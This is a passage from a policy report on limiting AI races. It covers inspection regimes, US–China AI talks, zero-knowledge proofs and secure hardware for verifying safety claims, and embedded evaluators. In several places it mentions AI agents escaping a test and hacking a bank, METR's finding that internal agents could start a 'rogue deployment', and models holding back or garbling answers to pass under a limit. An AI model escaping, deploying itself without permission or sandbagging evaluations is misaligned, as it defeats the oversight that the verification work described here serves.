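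A government can therefore reduce its exposure by having officials read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and keeping only what it needs to act. This protects model weights and training methods well. It is less effective at protecting the findings most likely to alarm a rival state, such as a sudden jump in automated research, because a spy can pass those on in one sentence.

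### Evidence that reporting changed a state's behaviour

To show that a report caused a government to race, researchers would need to know what the government had planned beforehand. The best evidence would be budget drafts and intelligence estimates from just before and just after officials read the report. A spending increase already in the earlier draft would not count. Much of this material will stay classified for decades, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could examine it sooner.

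Researchers could get a more immediate test of confidentiality from the 30-day access period, when the home government knows about a model and the public does not. If Chinese agencies repeatedly moved up chip purchases or launched emergency projects during these periods, and did so less often in other months, leaks or spying would be a likely explanation. Ten models would give at most 300 days to study, which may be too few to detect a small effect. Researchers would also have to exclude periods when the press had already reported on the model, as it did with the talks before Mythos.

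To test for the calming effect, researchers could ask officials to estimate their own side's lead and recommend a level of spending, before and after reading a report. If recommendations fell when the lead was larger than expected, but did not rise as much when it was smaller, reporting would reduce racing on average. If officials asked for more money in both cases, they would be using accurate information to justify a decision they had already made.

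## Information exchange between rival states

Rival states have no common authority that could collect their reports, so each knows only what the other discloses and what its own spies and satellites can find. A state may want to prove that it is holding back on a dangerous technology, but any inspection it allows may also reveal its weaknesses to its rival. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in arms control.

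### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when a deal would save both sides money. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough, because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors in and so must have some further reason for refusing inspections.

In their model, one state might build weapons and another watches it. A deal has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency: the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay. This holds when

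δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the expected gain from a secret weapons effort. The effort costs k and succeeds each period with probability λ, and success is worth G more than the punishment for being caught. On the left, S is the total value the deal saves, which is the most the watcher could offer as a reward for compliance. τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the discount factor. If k = 1, S = 5.3, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and G = 35, the watcher needs at least a 39% chance of detection each period. If G is only 20, 8% is enough. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons is therefore easier to police than a total ban, because a few extra bombs matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

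The second requirement is security, which means that inspections must not give the inspecting state so much useful information that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always satisfy both states, however tempting it was to cheat. A deal is impossible when the inspections needed for transparency would reveal more than security allows.

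The United States and the Soviet Union met both requirements in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The missiles sat on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one production site. They also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the design of any other missile. Both sides knew that some cheating might escape notice, but they judged the chance of detection high enough.

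Iraq, by contrast, had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. Inspectors needed access to both, but the same access would have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

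The Iraq case shows that a state with no banned weapons can still have good reasons to refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have let inspectors in and there would have been no war. The case can't prove that, because Washington also wanted Saddam gone and might not have accepted a report that Iraq had no such weapons.

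The inspections an AI agreement required would depend on what it limited. Satellites can count large data centres, so a cap on building them might need few inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked this way because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. A limit on what developers train inside a data centre would be much harder to check. Inspectors would have to examine the computing jobs, which might reveal training methods and security weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied, but this fails if either state can spy on the inspector, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

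### Trading technology for restraint

A rival might also hold back because it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard stops pursuing one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

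In the model, two states build up stocks of AI knowledge. A state that pays for research may make a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. One discovery will be transformative AI, though nobody knows which, and the first state to reach it wins the race. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts research, the pact ends permanently and the two states go back to competing.

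When the leader shares its discoveries, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both have fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. But sharing lowers the leader's payoff in every later period. In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to the leader while only the leader has it, and 0.45 to each state once both have it.

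The pact is self-enforcing only if both states prefer it to a race, which depends on how many discoveries ahead the leader is. In the same example, the winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The pact holds if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader will probably win anyway, so it stops sharing.

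Higher stakes can help sustain the pact. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the pact would not hold at any gap, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race. In the one-shot models, by contrast, a greater loss from a rival's victory makes competitors more reckless.

Whether the pact helps also depends on the value of ordinary AI discoveries. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a pact. If it is very high, both states race however large the gap between them. At values in between, the pact can work if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

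Stafford and Trager find cases where a leader can keep its rival from racing by sharing technology but not by paying cash. A leader that only paid would pull further ahead each year and have less reason to keep paying. The rival would foresee this and start racing before the payments stopped. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

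The pact can survive some secrecy. If the laggard could do research unseen, it might still choose not to when transformative AI was far off or accidents would do great harm. If the leader could hide its discoveries, the two could agree that it would share them at fixed intervals. That deal might collapse through bad luck, because a leader that had discovered nothing would look the same as one that was hiding its discoveries. Stafford and Trager test these two kinds of secrecy separately, but real rivals would face both.

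One possible precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built them within a decade, and the negotiators added promises of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Still, at least one historian denies that the treaty traded civilian technology for restraint, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. The treaty also restrained the countries that were behind, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for most of the Cold War.

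The United States and China are a poor fit for this bargain in late 2026. They disagree about the size of the gap between them, and many developers expect transformative AI soon, so the country that is behind has a strong reason to try to build it. Ordinary AI research is also harder to separate from dangerous AI research than civilian reactors are from bombs.

### What governments with safety institutes share

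Actual exchanges have been much more modest. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024, connects government bodies that study and test AI models. China was not a founding member. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that participants promised to share research findings, results from domestic tests, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to withhold. In a trial, members jointly tested models using software from Britain and Singapore.

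Thurnherr proposes two questions for the British and American institutes, which have the best access to leading developers. One is whether the information could include a company's secrets. The other is whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The answers sort information into three groups:

- The institutes should share by default their standards for testing and for managing risk, their testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
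- They should decide case by case on early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of capability, and test results for models that are already on sale.
- They should normally keep back test results for unreleased models, access to those models, company secrets, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

The proposal is tentative, and Thurnherr marks many of the risks and benefits as unclear. It still helps show the limits of trust, because even in a network made up largely of friendly governments, Thurnherr would share the definition of an incident freely but not the details of an attack on a developer. Two close allies can protect a secret more easily than a network can, and Britain and the United States have gone further with each other, jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024.

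### Topics that rivals could work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether joint work between states that distrust each other would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a state's rival more than the state itself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

Verification research and shared protocols are the areas best suited to exchange between rival states. Verification research develops methods for checking claims about AI systems and computing equipment. This work mostly confirms what a developer has already said, so it need not make any model more capable. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an incident or standards for protecting model weights, mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form.

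Cooperating on shared infrastructure and model testing is harder. A rival could use a shared computing cluster for its own purposes or plant a hidden weakness in shared software. Testing a model's hacking skill might require detailed knowledge of the networks it could attack. Bucknall and colleagues based these rankings on argument rather than measurements of risk, and they warn that each area contains safer and more dangerous topics. In verification research, a rival that helped build a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance.

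Scientists in rival states already work together more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China became the most frequent foreign partner in American AI safety research.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The leaders of the United States and China agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides kept American chip export controls out of the discussion.

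Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at the White House later that week. In their statements, both governments promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American statement uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI". In its account of the talks, China added that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

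On 10 November, Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two leaders were to meet in Shenzhen the following week as the next step. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

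The governments announced the channel before explaining how it would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

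The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes any wider exchange harder. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

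This matters for both kinds of deal described above. If Chinese testers got access to an American model for a joint safety test, Washington would worry that they were also collecting its outputs for training. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader mainly offers technology, and a laggard that can already get much of that technology by distillation has less reason to make concessions for it. Washington might see this as a reason to block distillation first, but Beijing could take a crackdown as proof that the United States never meant to share.

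### Four kinds of exchange compared

States could exchange incident notices, evaluation methods, safety techniques or information about their capability levels. These differ in how they help the recipient and in what they reveal.

| Exchange | What the recipient can do with it | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Protect its networks and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack | That a system with a certain ability exists, and that its developer lost control of it |
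| Evaluation method | Find the same danger in its own models | Ways to draw out hidden abilities, and which dangers the sender takes seriously |
| Safety technique | Make its own models safer | Methods that also make models more useful |
| Capability level | Judge who is ahead | The size of the gap, and that a given ability is achievable |

Sharing an evaluation method can be harmless or very revealing. General rules for running a fair test reveal little. But testers also look for ways to get a model's best performance, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that one early trick, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

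Safety techniques vary just as much in how safely a state can share them with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. Few AI safety techniques are so easy to separate from techniques that make a system more competitive. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and easier to sell.

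Capability levels are the riskiest information for rival states to exchange. In a one-shot race, knowing them can lead close rivals to abandon their precautions, and between states this knowledge could also affect military plans. Even if a state reported its level honestly, its rivals could not tell from the figure whether it was slowing down unless it updated the figure often.

### Starting with incident notices

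Rival states could naturally begin with incident notices, because both benefit from a warning whichever is ahead. Suppose an American developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States. The US government could prevent retaliation by telling them within hours that the break-in was an accident, which systems were affected and whether it was still going on. It would not have to explain how the model worked or how it got out.

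However, a government can warn only about incidents it knows of. Where American laws require developers to report incidents, they often allow days to do so. Messages to Beijing could therefore lag behind the events they are meant to explain, unless developers had to tell Washington within hours. The two governments also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, each could treat the other's silence about a minor failure as bad faith.

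The serious objection to incident notices is that they cannot verify restraint. A year without a notice could mean that the rival had no incidents, failed to detect them or hid them. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be racing or holding back. It expects a serious incident in 40% of years if the rival is racing and 20% if it is holding back, and thinks the rival reports half of its incidents either way. After a year without a notice, the chance that the rival is racing falls only from 50% to 47%. If a racing state would hide every incident while a restrained one still reported half, a year without a notice would instead raise the chance to 53%.

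The objection is a valid reason not to rely on incident notices to enforce a slowdown, but states could still have them. A hotline can prevent a war over an accident even if both states are racing. It could do harm if leaders cited it as proof that the other side was behaving well, or if the recipient learned of a new ability from a notice and sped up in response. Limiting the first message to what the recipient needs for its defence would reduce the second danger.

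To verify restraint, each state would need to see the other's conduct, such as how much computing power it uses for training, which again creates a conflict between transparency and security. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop the verification tools together, even before agreeing on any limit. The rivals would work in the open and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws, so that neither had to trust the other's engineers.

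## Proving safety claims without revealing capabilities

Companies, as well as states, could use verification tools. A developer whose model is below an agreed limit wants its rivals to know this, since they may then hold back too. But it does not want to give them the model, its score, or the methods used to produce them. Cryptographers have studied how to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else since the 1980s.

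### One claim, from commitment to publication

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about making dangerous viruses, with an agreed limit of 300 correct answers. A developer's unreleased model gets 214 right. The developer wants to prove that the model scored below 300 without revealing anything else.

The developer starts by publishing a hash of the model's weights, the same kind of short code that Anthropic published for the software flaws it was keeping secret. Changing a single weight would change the code, so the developer cannot later substitute a weaker model. Publishing a hash this way is called making a commitment. The auditor who wrote the test also commits to the questions and to the program that controls which tools the model may use and how long it may reason.

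The developer then runs the test and commits to a log of the results. It has to mix a long random number into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched.

The log is meant to stop the developer from choosing its luckiest run. A model with a 31% chance of answering each question correctly ought to fail, but it would pass by scoring below 300 in about 24% of runs. With ten secret attempts, the developer would have a 93% chance of at least one pass. The log doesn't prevent this if the developer leaves runs out of it, but the auditor can supply the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. Every run would then give the same answers, so repeating the test wouldn't help the developer.

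A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them, while someone bluffing has about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. The friend is then convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

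Software turns the arithmetic of an AI model's test into equations, and the proof lets outsiders check those equations at points the developer could not predict. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs that stay the same size however large the model is.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out a statement close to the one needed here. An auditor sees the model's architecture, the evaluation texts, the commitment to the weights and a claimed score, but learns nothing more about the weights or the intermediate calculations. The score measures how well the model meets its training objective, so the method might suit a limit on perplexity. But it makes public the exact score and the architecture, which competitors would like to know. The developer in the example would need a version that hid both and proved only "below 300".

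Finally, the developer publishes the hashes, the limit and the proof, which anyone can check. If it later sells the model, it can supply each answer with a proof that the answer came from the same weights.

### Testing inside secure hardware

A cheaper method is to run the test in a sealed part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the memory there, so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

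Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The hardware first signs a statement identifying the software it is running. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then send in the model and the test, encrypted so only the sealed part can read them. The sealed part runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed certificate that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The certificate goes into a public log. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train its next model on them. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer normally would see the questions because it runs the test itself.

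Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their sealed environment could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from doing without a GPU, and the researchers think that GPUs with built-in sealing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

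The prototype's accuracy is a bigger concern than its price. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it in the prototype, where it scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The grading program could not parse roughly a tenth of the compressed model's answers. Excluding those, the compressed model scored 57.4%.

Errors like these hurt a developer on most benchmarks, but they help when the aim is to score below a limit. With a limit of 55%, the full model would fail, but the compressed model would pass and its certificate would be genuine. A developer could even train its model to garble answers on purpose.

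### The falling cost of zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on a trusted chip, but until recently they were too slow for large models. Chen, Tang and Kang's *ZKTorch* (2025) produced proofs at least three times smaller than those from specialised methods, and did so up to six times faster than a general-purpose method. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still considered the technique too resource-intensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated it as needing more research and found that none of the four vendors reviewed offered it.

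Two months later, Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it can generate proofs for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens a second on a single H100 GPU. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

At 110 tokens a second, one chip could cover a million-token test in two and a half hours. A long test of AI agents might use a billion tokens, which would take 105 days on one chip or about a day on a hundred. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so a frontier model may well need more chip time.

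FlashProve shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules. To prove a test score, a developer would also have to prove that the grading was correct. This is fairly easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for a hacking test, because the proof would not cover the computers that the model attacks.

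### What still depends on trust

The table compares the two technical methods with an embedded evaluator, assuming that only a pass or a general conclusion becomes public.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer learns | The questions and its exact score | That its model passed | Whatever the evaluator shares |
| Auditor or evaluator learns | That the model passed | That the model passed | Scores, methods and plans for other models |
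| Rivals and the public learn | That a model exists and passed | The same | The evaluator's conclusions |
| Everyone has to trust | The test and the proof software | The test and the hardware's maker | The evaluator's skill, independence and discretion |

Cryptography cannot fix a bad test. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A low score can be equally uninformative, because the model may have held back or lacked a tool that someone will later give it.

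A hash also leaves some uncertainty about the model's identity. Developers adjust their models often, and each adjustment produces a new hash, so a rule would have to specify how large a change requires a new test. Customers can use proofs attached to answers to check whether a company has switched models. But outsiders don't receive answers from internal models, so someone inside the company would have to do that check.

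With secure hardware, people have to trust the maker instead of the developer. In the prototype, the maker was Amazon, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. If three makers' products each had an independent 5% chance of a secret flaw, a forger who needed all three flaws would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of success. But a thief would need only one flaw to steal the model, and the chance of at least one would be 14%. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem, although *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns of gaps between their assumptions and actual use.

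Developers would find it hardest to prove that they have no other model. A developer could truthfully show that one model was below the limit while training a much stronger one. Ruling this out requires accounting for all of the developer's computing power. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would help, since they would record the chip-hours, user, model and data for each job.

Even if stronger auditing reduces the error to 6%, as hoped, a company could still hide a large project. For a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, 6% is 30,000 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in a little over three months.

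### METR's pilot with four developers

An embedded evaluator has a better chance of finding a second model because they can read internal documents and ask staff what they are working on. The nearest thing to an industry-wide trial is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Four companies took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They let METR test the strongest models they had in-house and read the raw reasoning those models write before answering. They also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

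METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report covering all four. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against security and monitoring.

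METR let companies redact or anonymise their information and tried not to invite comparisons between them. In terms of the race models, this was a fairly good arrangement because it told lawmakers about a danger common to the leading developers while revealing little to rivals about who was ahead.

METR acknowledges that the arrangement did less to hold individual companies to account. Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. A company with an alarming private report would have had the most reason to leave. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. However, the companies could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week early only to notify them.

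### Evaluators inside Anthropic and Amodei's proposal

Testing before a release usually involves much less access. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) could run its own tests for ten business days. It also had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the published summary.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

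In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A zero-knowledge proof could not have produced this judgement, because the evaluator had to weigh different kinds of evidence. The judgement also gave competitors an idea of how far Anthropic had got by July.

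Dario Amodei wants to make this kind of access compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described evaluators who would report incidents, examine how companies trained their models, and check that the companies kept their safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included embedded evaluators. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), every frontier company would have to give these evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Companies would also have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Key sensitive information would go to evaluators or regulators.

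A law could end silent withdrawals and let someone other than the company decide on redactions. Evaluators working at every leading company could also warn each company if another had sped up, without revealing how advanced any of them was. That would shorten the monitoring lag that makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks secret because publishing a bad rating could start a run. Publishing an evaluator's verdict on an AI developer could similarly provoke its rivals, so a law would need to specify which conclusions evaluators publish, as well as which evidence.

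### How a perfect proof can still encourage racing

In the virus example, the proof hides the score of 214, but it reveals that the developer has a new model, roughly when the developer tested it, and that it lacks a particular dangerous ability. Because danger and capability tend to rise together, rivals can use a pass, or the lack of one, to estimate how advanced the developer is.

Suppose a rival will speed up its research if it thinks the developer is at least 60% likely to be advanced. The rival knows that 40% of advanced developers' models would pass the test, compared with 90% of other developers' models. Every developer whose model passes publishes a proof.

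| Rival's initial estimate that the developer is advanced | Estimate after a proof | Estimate if no proof appears | Effect of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 86% | Rival starts to speed up in 35% of cases |
| 65% | 45% | 92% | Rival stops speeding up in 57.5% of cases |

The same perfect proofs can therefore cause pursuit or prevent it, depending on what the rival believed beforehand. The calculation leaves out any caution the danger itself might prompt. Hiding the exact score changes neither result, because the rival responds only to whether a proof appears.

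A fixed schedule would hide more. If a developer published one proof every quarter, covering all its models under a single hash, rivals could not tell whether it had built a new model that quarter. They would still notice a missing proof.

A developer also has to change its safety argument as its models improve. While a model is weak, the developer can show that it can't do something dangerous. Once it can, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. A rival who notices this change knows that the model has become more capable, even if the developer publishes no evidence.

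### Safety claims ranked by what they reveal

The claims in this table are ordered from least to most revealing. The order is a matter of judgement, since no study has measured how rivals respond to each claim.

| Claim | What a rival learns about capability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No single employee can copy the model's weights | Almost nothing | Inspection by an evaluator |
| The company has paused capabilities research | Its technology is not advancing for now | Logs of all computing, and an evaluator |
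| No training run has exceeded a compute limit | An upper limit on the scale of its training | The same |
| A model scored below the limit on a dangerous-capability test | The model exists and lacks the ability | Zero-knowledge proof or secure hardware |
| Safeguards contain a dangerous model | The model has the ability | An evaluator who tries to defeat the safeguards |
| A model achieved a particular score on a dangerous-capability test | How strong the ability is, and perhaps the size of the lead | Any of the methods above |

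The wording of a safety claim can change how much it reveals. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before using it for capabilities research. Stanton reports that Amodei suggests a legal waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that proved only that it had paused would reveal little, but one that publicly proved it was observing this waiting period would reveal that it had just built a much stronger model. An evaluator could instead confirm the wait privately and publish the finding some months later.

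Cryptography helps least with claims about pauses and compute limits, which are among the most useful claims for companies trying to keep to a shared pace. A developer can prove a test result for one model from start to finish, but a pause is a claim about every chip the company uses. Confirming a pause still requires complete records and people inside the company who would notice another training run.
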